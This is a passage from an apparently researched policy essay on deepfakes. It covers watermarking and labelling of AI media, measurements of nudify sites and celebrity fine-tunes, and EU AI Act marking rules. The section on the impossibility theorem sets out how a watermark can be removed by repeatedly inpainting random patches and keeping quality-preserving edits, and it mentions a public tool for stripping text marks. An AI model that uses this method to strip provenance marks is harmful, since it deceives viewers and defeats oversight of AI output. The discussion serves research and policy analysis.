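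These results are more useful for judging enforcement than for judging whether sites reappear after a shutdown, because nobody had shut down the nine sites. The sites were still using mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, so the pressure that supporters recommend had hardly begun.

Supporters argue that closing sites helps even if some reopen, because each obstacle deters some users. At present a curious teenager can search for a nudify tool, sign up with an email address and get his first pictures free. If he had to find an unlisted site, pay in cryptocurrency or install a model on a gaming computer, he might give up, and most people acting on impulse probably would. Sellers also have to keep paying to replace domains, payment accounts and advertising, which makes a business that depends on cheap traffic less attractive.

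This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Visit counts measure how many people a site reaches, and people turned away from one site may use another. A fair test would track total traffic to all such tools, including new ones, and the number of people who report being targeted.

The argument is weakest for the hobbyist who already has a model at home and needs no host, app store or payment firm. He needs an intermediary only if he wants others to see the result. Many makers do, since ISD's analysis found that people commit this abuse for power, control and public humiliation as well as for sexual reasons. Removing the pictures from large platforms takes away much of that audience, although he may only want to reach a school group chat with 30 members.

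## The case against relying on these tools, and the questions that divide the views

A hobbyist who makes a fake at home and sends it to a group chat of 30 people escapes nearly every tool described so far. Sceptics expect the most harmful makers to work increasingly this way, while the tools catch everyone else. Sceptics also worry that a mark can embarrass someone who used AI innocently, and that once viewers expect marks, they may misjudge unmarked media.

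### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

A company that hosts a generator can fix a broken watermark quickly because every new image comes from its own servers. A developer who has released a model's weights can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. If the watermark is added in a separate step, anyone who downloads the model can also skip that step, as *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) notes for text. For images, *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* notes that deleting one line of code is enough.

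Marks trained into the weights are harder to remove, but the developer normally trains in one fixed message, so every copy carries the same mark. Once one skilled person removes it and uploads the cleaned model, others can use that model without knowing how to remove the mark. Putting a better mark in the next release doesn't change the old copies.

Supporters can answer that most people will switch to newer models for better pictures, and that their images will then carry the new mark. That is probably true of most hobbyists, but it is less reassuring about abuse, since the crude face swaps of the DeepFaceLab era did harm even though viewers could often tell they were fake.

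### The impossibility theorem

The best-known technical objection applies to hosted services too. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably spoiling the output. A "weak" one only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as compression or cropping. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the remover has two things:

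- *A way to judge quality.* The remover can tell whether a changed version answers the original prompt as well as the marked one did. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging work is no harder than producing it, so the watermarked model could itself act as the judge.
- *A way to make small random changes.* Some minimum share of the changes must leave the quality intact. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good output to any other, and must do so reasonably fast.

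To remove a watermark, an attacker blanks out a small random square of the watermarked picture and has a weaker model that adds no watermark fill it in. The attacker keeps the result if it is as good as before, discards it if not, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the picture is effectively a random draw from all the good pictures that fit the prompt, and no longer has any connection to the watermark's secret key.

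A usable detector must rarely flag unmarked files, so only a small share of all good pictures can count as marked. If the detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked files, a random good picture escapes it with probability 1 − ε. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees the remover a success rate of only about (1 − ε)/2, because it assumes only that the random changes work well for outputs of at least median quality. If ε is 10%, that rate is 45%. If the changes also work well for poorer outputs, the rate approaches 1 − ε. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore makes removal slightly easier.

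A person removing a watermark doesn't need the key, the detector or the name of the watermarking method. The new image can also differ from the original, because a forger who wants to show a politician in handcuffs can use any convincing image of that scene.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on two image watermarks, making 100 successful changes to each picture. One was Stable Signature, which puts the mark in the latent decoder. Before the attack, about six in a million unmarked pictures would have scored as high as a typical marked one. Afterwards, about 6% would have, which is far too many for reliable detection. GPT-4 judged the altered pictures only slightly worse than the originals. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary because the model that altered the pictures wasn't much weaker than the one that made them.

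### What researchers have argued since

The theorem puts no limit on how many changes the remover might need. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) attacked three text watermarks by swapping words, rewriting sentences or paraphrasing whole documents, for up to 1,000 steps. If the random changes worked as the theorem requires, the final text would bear no trace of where it started. But in all 4,555 tests, language models could tell which of two starting texts it came from.

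Judging quality was also harder than the theorem assumes. Compared with human verdicts, the best automated judge scored 77 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time after people excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

This is good evidence that the attack was clumsy in 2025, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe, because a text can lose its mark while it still resembles the original. Zhang and colleagues also expect better models to help the remover more than the defender, since those models will be more skilled at judging and altering files. For images, *BitMark* (2025) reports that its watermark, made for one type of generator, withstood the same attack, but the developers were testing their own system.

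*CLUE-MARK* (2024) contains a separate proof that no image watermark can be perfectly robust while also being reliable and undetectable without the key. "Perfectly robust" is an extremely demanding standard here, since the mark must survive every change that preserves quality, and the proof gives a forger no practical method. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) gives a security proof against removers who add disturbances to marked images and submit them to the detector in batches, which matters now that Google has opened its detector to the public. This proof doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because their remover never consults the detector. Such a remover could, however, use a public detector to learn when to stop.

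Little of this applies to careless users. Someone making a birthday card doesn't alter it a hundred times to hide where it came from, and the person behind the McConnell hoax apparently didn't either. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks are useful against people who make little effort. But skilled people can build removal tools for everyone else to use. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports that a free tool for stripping the mark from Claude's text appeared on GitHub within 24 hours. A user then needs only to know that the tool exists and care enough to run it.

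### What to infer from a missing mark

Suppose 30% of the images on a platform are AI-made, and 40% of those still carry a readable mark when somebody checks. Out of 1,000 images, 700 are genuine, 120 are AI-made and marked, and 180 are AI-made and unmarked. A viewer who finds no mark is looking at one of 880 images, of which 180 are AI-made, so the chance is 20.5%. The general formula is

P(AI | no mark) = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)],

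where a is the share of images that are AI-made and m is the share of those that still carry a mark. It ignores false alarms, which are rare at strict settings.

Checking has lowered the viewer's estimate from 30% to 20.5%, which is useful but modest. If the AI images instead come from people who want to deceive, and only 2% of them carry a mark, then 294 of the 994 unmarked images are AI-made. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is then 29.6%, almost the same as the 30% estimate before checking.

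Deceivers also benefit when other people mark AI images honestly. If 90% of AI images carried marks, only 4.1% of unmarked pictures would be AI-made, so viewers would learn to trust unmarked pictures. Someone who strips the mark from a fake could then exploit that trust.

Signatures on genuine photos work the other way round, because a missing signature makes an image more suspicious. The formula becomes a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − s)], where s is the share of genuine photos that carry a signature. This assumes that no AI image carries a camera's signature, which isn't quite true, as the flying pug showed. The table still uses 30% as the share of AI images.

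| Share carrying the mark or signature | Chance that an image without an AI mark is AI-made | Chance that an image without a camera signature is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| 40% | 20.5% | 41.7% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 81.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 97.7% |

While few photographers sign their images, a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery, and it is a mistake to dismiss a video because it is unsigned. If 90% of photographers signed, suspicion would be reasonable, but 70 of the 370 unsigned images would still be genuine. Some would come from witnesses with old phones or good reasons to stay anonymous, the people WITNESS was worried about in 2022.

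Defenders can reply that a mark is strong evidence when present, no matter how much other content lacks one. Also, the relevant figure is sometimes the share of a single source's media that is marked, as with a finance ministry that signs all its videos.

### Honest users carry the marks

People who have nothing to hide rarely strip marks, so they bear most of the consequences. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt (2026) that the EU's marking rules were a response to a deepfake threat that never really materialised, and that they will mostly hurt people who use AI properly. Someone who asks Claude to tidy up a draft can end up with the same mark as someone who asks it to write the whole thing. The EU's code of practice doesn't require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated, but Anthropic marks it anyway. Masnick accepts that separating edited text from generated text would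 be complicated.

The embarrassment could have consequences. MIDiA Research notes that LinkedIn has begun flagging AI content and showing it to fewer people, and that some Claude users fear for their reputations. So far the fear seems to have had little effect, since Anthropic said it had seen no notable drop in usage.

Masnick is more persuasive about text than about deepfakes. His view that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" may hold for political fakes, but hardly for sexual ones, given the traffic to nudify sites. Defenders of the tools can add that a text mark identifies the model, not the writer, and that light editing often leaves too few marked words to detect, as Masnick concedes. Employers and teachers who treat any use of AI as cheating cause much of the unfairness, but the people they accuse are still harmed.

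### Calling real footage fake

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that a guilty person gets from claiming that real evidence is fake. Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new "fake news"* reports that in 2025 President Trump said footage of someone throwing an object from a White House window was "probably AI", after his press team had indicated that it was real. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that all sides in the Iran war exploited doubt about whether evidence was real, and that American and Israeli denials of civilian casualties fed this doubt. In March 2026, social media users cited an AI video as proof that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, a claim that Tuquero, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated "Pants on Fire".

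Carelessly enhancing real footage can do as much damage as faking it. After federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, someone used AI to make an image from the real footage look clearer and more dramatic. WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film* (2026) describes how people then used the altered image to discredit the genuine evidence. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, nevertheless thinks the case shows that people "can still show what's real with video".

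The largest experiments support Gregory. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments in which over 15,000 American adults read about or watched real scandals involving politicians, then read a made-up response from the politician. When the evidence was a written report, politicians who falsely called it fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic largely failed against video, though in one experiment it worked for politicians who blamed their opponents. Schiff and colleagues first submitted the paper in April 2022, before Stable Diffusion came out, so viewers may be more willing to doubt video now.

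A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found that the tactic can work against video. In early 2024, 182 people, most of them students, watched genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words, with the suggestion that the politicians were drunk. Those who read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 for those who read an apology. The people who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the clip was fake.

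But an apology also admits the offence. Grohmann and colleagues did not include a group that read no response, and they attribute only about a sixth of the difference to people doubting the clip. Admitting the offence may account for the rest.

People can also disbelieve a denial. In Sudan in 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a recording, and one person replied that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public trusted his post less than one containing an actual deepfake.

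People can doubt a real photo even when nobody has called it fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photo believed it was synthetic. Among people who thought the image was AI-generated, rightly or wrongly, demand for the outlet's newsletter and perceptions of its quality were about ten percentage points lower. The researchers couldn't assign beliefs, so some of that gap may reflect existing distrust of the outlet.

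### How labels affect posts that have none

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Of the participants who had seen AI labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms, but the results suggest that labels do less good than people expect.

Each participant judged the claims in 24 posts. Half the claims were true and half false, and within each half, six posts had AI images and six had human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and another saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. As intended, labels helped participants reject slightly more of the false claims with AI images (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But participants who saw labels also believed more false claims with human-made images, and fewer true claims with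 AI images.

Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference was barely statistically significant. People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, when it only described the picture. They also didn't fully trust the labels. In the group whose labels were perfectly accurate, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabeled AI images.

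Sceptics' main fear is that labels will make unlabelled fakes look true. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of them with AI images. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. People's belief that the event had happened was 0.27 standard deviations lower when the image was labelled. People who saw labels also believed the unlabelled images slightly more, by 0.057 standard deviations. That increase was mostly for genuine photos, and for unlabelled AI images it was small enough to be due to chance.

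*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 participants, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and that labels reduced belief in true posts. The second effect appears in text too. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), with 4,976 participants, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false.

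The evidence that labelling harms true posts is strong, but the evidence that it boosts unlabelled fakes is much weaker. Some extra trust in unlabelled images is reasonable, since they are more likely to be genuine when honest makers label their synthetic ones, but it is a mistake when the maker is trying to deceive. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention a possible remedy from an earlier study of fact-checked headlines, in which adding "Verified" labels to some headlines cancelled the boost to the unlabelled ones. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose Content Credentials support it. All of these experiments took place in a single sitting, so they can't show how people would behave after years of seeing labels.

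### What sceptics would do instead

Many sceptics would rather have laws that target harmful conduct than laws that target the technology. Fraud, extortion and harassment are wrong whether the offender uses a cloned voice, a stolen photo or a typed letter. A rule about conduct doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, and it doesn't restrict people who use AI harmlessly. Investigators found Steve Kramer through phone records, without using a watermark.

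To guard against deception, sceptics recommend checking the source. Zhang and colleagues write that in many cases of disinformation, verifying where something came from matters more than whether AI made it. A grandmother who gets a desperate call that sounds like her grandson can hang up and ring the number she already has for him. A company can confirm a payment request the same way, and neither check depends on how good the fake is. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) includes the fabricated 2023 picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which an editor could likewise have checked by looking for a second photo from another angle.

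Defenders accept most of this but doubt that it is enough. A second channel helps a person who is being asked to do something, but not a woman whose classmates know that the nude picture of her is fake. The call-back habit also fails when people are frightened, and the scam works by frightening them.

Prosecution also has limits. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) points out that existing law reaches the maker of a deepfake only "if identified", and gives the software's supplier no reason to change anything. It proposes making negligent suppliers liable too, and allowing public access to deepfake technology only through company-run services. This restriction would give investigators far more evidence. It would also end the open release of many general-purpose models, which would hurt illustrators and researchers, and it would leave existing copies on people's computers.

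### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is over factual questions, and the answers may differ for a fake news photo, a fake nude and a fake phone call.

1. *How dispersed is production?* If most harmful media comes from a few hosted services and their customers, rules for those services can reach most of it. If it comes from modified models on home computers, the theorem hardly matters, because those makers can avoid adding a mark in the first place. The relevant count is of harmful files and victims, since a million hobbyists who harm nobody don't weaken the case for the tools.
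2. *Do generators apply marks, and do viewers see them?* Losses at each step multiply. If 80% of AI images get a mark, 70% of those marks survive uploading and platforms display half of the survivors, viewers see a notice on only 28% of AI images.
3. *Does the law reach makers?* The nurse's lawsuit would depend on finding the maker and on his being able to pay. A prosecutor can jail a penniless offender, but still has to find him.
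4. *Does removal keep pace?* Platforms have to take fakes down faster than people can make and repost them, without removing too much lawful material. Speed matters as much as volume, because a fake that disappears after 48 hours may already have reached everyone its maker wanted to see it.

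## How dispersed production is in fact

Almost anyone can now make synthetic media, but a few busy makers could still account for most of the files, and most of the harm could come from other people. Researchers have counted models, sites and accounts at each of the four stages, from training to distribution. Most of them studied sexual images of real people, so the evidence on that abuse is much better than the evidence on fraud or political fakes.

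### Base models

Training is the most concentrated stage. To see which models people use for sexual video, Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular families of open-weight video models on Civitai, on an archive of Civitai's models, and on six Reddit forums. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a large anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026 and estimated which models had made them.

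| Where they looked | What they counted | Leading model family | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Sexual videos | Wan | 94% |
| Civitai and the archive | Models for sexual video | Wan | 62% |
| Three sexual Reddit forums | Search results for each family | Stable Video Diffusion | 46% |
| Message board | Sexual fakes, video | Wan | 67% |
| Message board | Sexual fakes, images | Stable Diffusion | about 42% |

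The first three rows leave out closed models because Kamachee and colleagues searched only for open ones. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on Civitai, so its lead in sexual video there mostly reflects its general popularity. Image production is less concentrated than video production, since more than half of the images on the message board came from outside the Stable Diffusion family. Still, a safeguard that Alibaba built into its next video model would affect far more makers than one added by any single Civitai user.

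### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed generators are much better than open ones, people who want a convincing fake have a reason to use a hosted service, where the company can mark the output and keep records. If open generators are about as good, people lose that reason.

Kamachee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that closed systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo often approached broadcast quality. They also wrote that a small fraction of the sexual video fakes they had seen looked "entirely indistinguishable" from real video. Those fakes probably came from open models, so the best open models could already fool careful viewers in short clips.

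Open video models still have practical limits. Cui and colleagues found that most videos on the message board lasted five to eight seconds. They report that SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and that Wan 2.1 needs 24, which is more than many home computers have.

None of this shows how open generators compare with closed ones, and the size of the quality gap in late 2026 remains uncertain. The gap matters more for some fakes than others. Most large hosted services refuse to make sexual images of real people (Grok was the notorious exception), so people who want them will use an open model even if it is worse. Someone faking a news clip can use either, and will probably choose whichever is easier and looks better.

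The largest gap in the evidence is voice. These studies counted only pictures and video, so they don't show how many voice clones come from a few companies rather than from downloaded models. The fake Biden calls were made with a hosted service, but that is one case.

### Fine-tunes of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the downloadable models on Civitai that imitate particular people. They used the site's data feed to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439 by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a base model produces without altering the model itself. According to tutorials, making one took as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a computer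 with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The "Celebrity" tag was applied loosely, since one of the people imitated had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. To check who the models depicted, the researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is a newer open image generator, released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the models imitated identifiable people, 96% of whom were women. Models of identifiable people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models, and uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month Flux came out.

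*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a separate survey, reports a similar total. Civitai had flagged 33,804 of 221,304 items, or about 15%, as depicting a real person. The two counts cover the same site and must overlap heavily, so they can be used to check each other but shouldn't be added together.

Both rely on what uploaders or the site chose to disclose. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform. Nearly all were labeled with the base model they were built for, but fewer than a quarter came with detailed information about their training. A count based on descriptions will therefore miss models whose makers did not disclose whom they depict. It will also miss models shared privately.

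### Many uploaders, uneven output

According to the Oxford figures, only 2,804 people had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models. About half of them, 1,397, had uploaded just one each, or 4% of the total. The other half had uploaded the remaining 96%, an average of more than 23 models each.

So a site could have removed nearly all of these models by acting against about 1,400 accounts. That is a small number compared with the millions of downloads, but far too many for a victim to sue. The most active uploader made 975 models, less than 3% of the total.

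Downloads were also spread out. The 100 most popular models, about 0.3% of the total, accounted for just under 10% of downloads, so removing them would have left the rest unaffected.

Demand for new models follows a similar pattern. Civitai let users offer small payments, called bounties, for models or images they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for a real person's likeness. All but 34 targeted women. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the likeness requests. The Gini coefficient for these requests, where 0 means that everybody posts equally and 1 means that one person posts everything, was 0.45, only slightly higher than the 0.41 for Civitai's ordinary requests.

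### What the repositories changed

Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests persisted. In 2025 it extended the ban to models of real people across the whole site, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 copies then appeared on Hugging Face, through an organised effort to archive Civitai's models. That is roughly 15% of what Civitai had hosted, by the Oxford count. The rest may have gone elsewhere or be stored on people's own computers.

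Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the archive. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left others up, and it didn't ban the uploaders.

### The nudify market

Published totals disagree most for nudify sites, largely because researchers define the market differently. In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites that let users upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised version. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest drew over 9 million. ISD included face-swappers, clothes-changing tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so some of those visitors presumably came for other reasons. The total may also count people more than once if they used several sites.

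Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 sites that sell nudifying as a service. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, tracks a group of leading sites. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) put traffic to ten of them at just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter. Growth alone can't explain so large a gap, so the choice of sites must account for much of it.

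The 181 websites have fewer than 181 operators. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. The evidence included identical site icons, shared servers and matching support email addresses. One operator ran separate promotional accounts on X for audiences of different genders and sexual orientations. The exact number of operators is unknown because owners had hidden their registration details on 80% of the 181 domains.

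The sites also depend on the same few suppliers. Cloudflare delivered 104 of the 181 sites, and Vercel served another 28. In the Indicator sample, Amazon or Cloudflare supported 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. ISD warns that the software that makes these sites dependent on a few companies also lets them move quickly, so if one supplier acts alone, the problem might only shift to another.

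Promotion is concentrated as well. ISD found 5,745 links to nudify sites in the posts it collected from X, and two sites accounted for 82% of them. Indicator found that Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 tools in about two months of autumn 2025. Yet social media supplied less than 4% of the visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's study. More than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. Cutting off adverts would therefore hinder new customers more than existing ones.

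Revenue is harder to measure, and the main figure for the whole market is still the estimate of up to $36 million a year. ISD found one site that claimed to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who brought it customers, at rates of up to 40% of the revenue. If that claim is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. Some services charge as little as $1 a picture, so a large number of fakes can bring in only modest revenue.

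### The people who use the tools

Use is the hardest stage to measure and probably the most dispersed. To observe it for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin of the research group AI Forensics set up image-editing demos on Hugging Face, which hosts 1.5 million pages for trying models in a browser. The demos recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. The researchers didn't advertise the pages as sexual.

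In one week they logged 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, almost always a woman. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so the requests could have come from a thousand people or a much smaller group. They also couldn't tell how many of the photos showed real people.

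Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing demos need no fine-tune, because the user uploads a photo and the model edits it. Seven of the nine models behind these demos undressed an AI-generated person when researchers prompted them to. About 1,400 accounts once made nearly all the celebrity models, but that adaptation stage matters less when a general-purpose editor can produce such images of anyone from a single picture. Counts of celebrity models may therefore be an increasingly incomplete measure of how dispersed production is.

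The message-board study points the same way. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fakes depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because one of the main sites in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. Their software for telling the two groups apart was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. But a real shift towards classmates, colleagues and former partners is plausible, since requests on the board for ordinary people like these outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one.

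Even on that board, a small core of active producers did much of the work of answering requests, sharing techniques and teaching newcomers, according to Cui and colleagues. The busiest made 780 items, about 3% of the total. If the site had banned that person, it would have lost a teacher as well as a producer, but about 97% of the material would still have appeared.

### The accounts that publish

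On large platforms, by contrast, specialists post most of the synthetic media that researchers have found. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), another AI Forensics report, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram in June 2025 for 13 hashtags on topics such as health, history, the Pope and Donald Trump. They ran the searches from Spain, Germany and Poland and examined the top 30 results for each. Two people judged every post separately, without seeing any AI label, and then settled their disagreements.

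About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. Of the 140 AI videos left after duplicates were removed, 121 (86%) came from accounts that specialised in AI content, and only nine came from accounts that mostly posted ordinary material. The Instagram results included just 13 AI posts, two of them from specialists, which is too few to support a conclusion.

Stanusch and colleagues call the specialists "Agentic AI Accounts" and describe them as partly or fully automated, but they didn't observe the automation. They put an account in this group if its ten most recent posts consisted entirely of AI imagery, so someone who makes one AI video a day by hand would also qualify.

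The sample has other limits. Search results differ from the personalised feeds where people do most of their watching, and top results favour posts that are already popular. The researchers also chose some topics because AI images about them had gone viral, which probably raised the AI share. They collected TikTok results on only two days.

The 86% figure shows that the posters were specialists but not how many there were, so it isn't a sign that a few accounts dominate. If each of the 121 videos came from a different account, production would be specialised and still widely dispersed.

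Most of the videos were also harmless or silly. One popular format showed world leaders as toddlers, and the most-watched AI video had 64 million views. Suppose one account posts 900 such clips while 100 schoolboys each make one fake nude of a classmate. The account has made 90% of the files, but only the schoolboys have harmed anyone. A platform labelling AI content would start with the account, but the 90% figure would not help a headteacher or police officer dealing with the fake nudes.

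### The measurement that would settle it

All of these studies started from places researchers could see, such as a public repository, a search engine or an open message board. ISD says its methods largely miss private groups and encrypted chats. People who work alone and share nothing in public are not counted, so the published figures probably make production look more concentrated than it is.

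A better study would take a random sample of victims who reported a fake to a helpline, a bank, a school or the police, and trace each fake back through the account that shared it, the person who made it, the tool and the base model. It would calculate the share of victims whose fakes passed through the ten largest actors at each stage. Fake nudes, cloned-voice calls and political fakes would each need their own sample.

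Many traces would fail, and researchers should report how many. Suppose they start with 1,000 victims, identify the tool in 600 cases, and find that the ten biggest tools made 480 of those fakes. That is 80% of the traced cases, but the share of all cases could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the other 400 fakes came from those ten tools, to 88%, if all of them did. Home-made fakes are probably the hardest to trace, which suggests that the true share is closer to 48%.

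Academics couldn't do this alone, because nudify sellers and their hosts don't publish the necessary records. Police can examine a suspect's computer, and courts and regulators can demand records from companies. Repeating the exercise after a major tool closes would also show how many of its customers had moved to other tools or to home computers.

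## Which makers the marking rules bind, and whether marks reach viewers

When many makers produce AI output, how much of it a marking rule covers depends largely on who is responsible for adding the marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, makes providers responsible for machine-readable marks and deployers responsible for disclosing deepfakes. Providers must also give people a way to check for the marks.

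Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably follow them.

### Who has to mark and who has to label

A company that offers a generator in the EU under its own name is a provider, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. That includes a two-person firm selling a greeting-card app built on OpenAI's image model. The firm can rely on OpenAI's mark, but it must still show that the mark is good enough. A firm becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies somebody else's generator, for example by training it on new data, and offers the result under its own name.

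The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. Anyone who releases a complete open-source image generator has to mark its output. A developer who releases only a component, such as a model's weights, does not have to, because the Act treats a model as unfinished until somebody adds at least an interface. So a hobbyist who downloads a set of weights and runs them with free software may be using a generator whose output nobody had a duty to mark. The Commission encourages developers who release only components to build marking into their models.

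The hobbyist probably has no duty to label the results either, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The Commission's final text lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as an example of exempt use, though summaries based on its May draft may give the opposite impression. The company behind the tool still has to mark the file. For example, the Commission says a family needn't label a Christmas card with deepfakes on it, but the provider must mark the pictures.

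The exemption ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity, so a video creator who makes a living from their channel must label deepfakes. Under the same test, a fraudster who clones voices for a living also counts as a deployer and must disclose each fake, though he is unlikely to comply.

Social networks that only carry other people's posts are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 doesn't require it. The largest platforms have a looser duty under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to reduce the risks they have to manage.

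| Who | Machine-readable mark | Notice that people can see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own generator | Required | Required on deepfakes it makes itself |
| Small firm selling an app built on another company's model | Required, but it can use the other company's mark | Required on deepfakes it makes itself |
| Developer of a complete open-source generator | Required | Required on deepfakes made for professional purposes |
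| Developer who releases only a model's weights | Encouraged | Required on deepfakes made for professional purposes |
| Studio or advertising agency using a generator | Not required, unless it builds its own | Required on deepfakes, with a lighter form for obvious art, fiction and satire |
| Private person posting on social media | Not required | Not required |
| Social network carrying the post | Encouraged to preserve it | Not required by Article 50 |

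The Commission reads "deep fake" broadly, to cover content resembling people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could exist. A realistic video of an invented performer can therefore need a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive, and an advert that makes a product look better than it is can count. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to find it.

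### Two layers of marks and a free detector

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which companies can sign as a recognised way to show that they comply. Its drafters concluded that no single technique yet does everything the Act asks for, so providers who sign must usually mark images, video and audio in two layers:

- *Signed metadata* stating that the content is AI-made. Content Credentials are one way to do this.
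- *An invisible watermark*, which is harder to separate from the content.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens. Providers may also log or fingerprint their past output, but under the Code this doesn't replace marking.

Besides marking files, providers under the Code must offer a detector, normally free, to anyone who may come across their output. A company with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. News media, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities get free access with no limit on volume. A small forum that wants to screen every upload isn't on that list, so a provider could still restrict its access.

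The Code is most lenient about software that people run themselves. Signatories normally have to protect the private key that signs the metadata, but they are exempt when the generator runs on a user's own computer and there is no secure way to protect the key. Anyone who extracts such a key could use it to sign other files. Signatories must also forbid users to strip metadata, but for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. These concessions are sensible, because stricter terms would be as hard to enforce as Stable Diffusion's licence was. But they leave the output of generators that people run themselves with the weakest protection.

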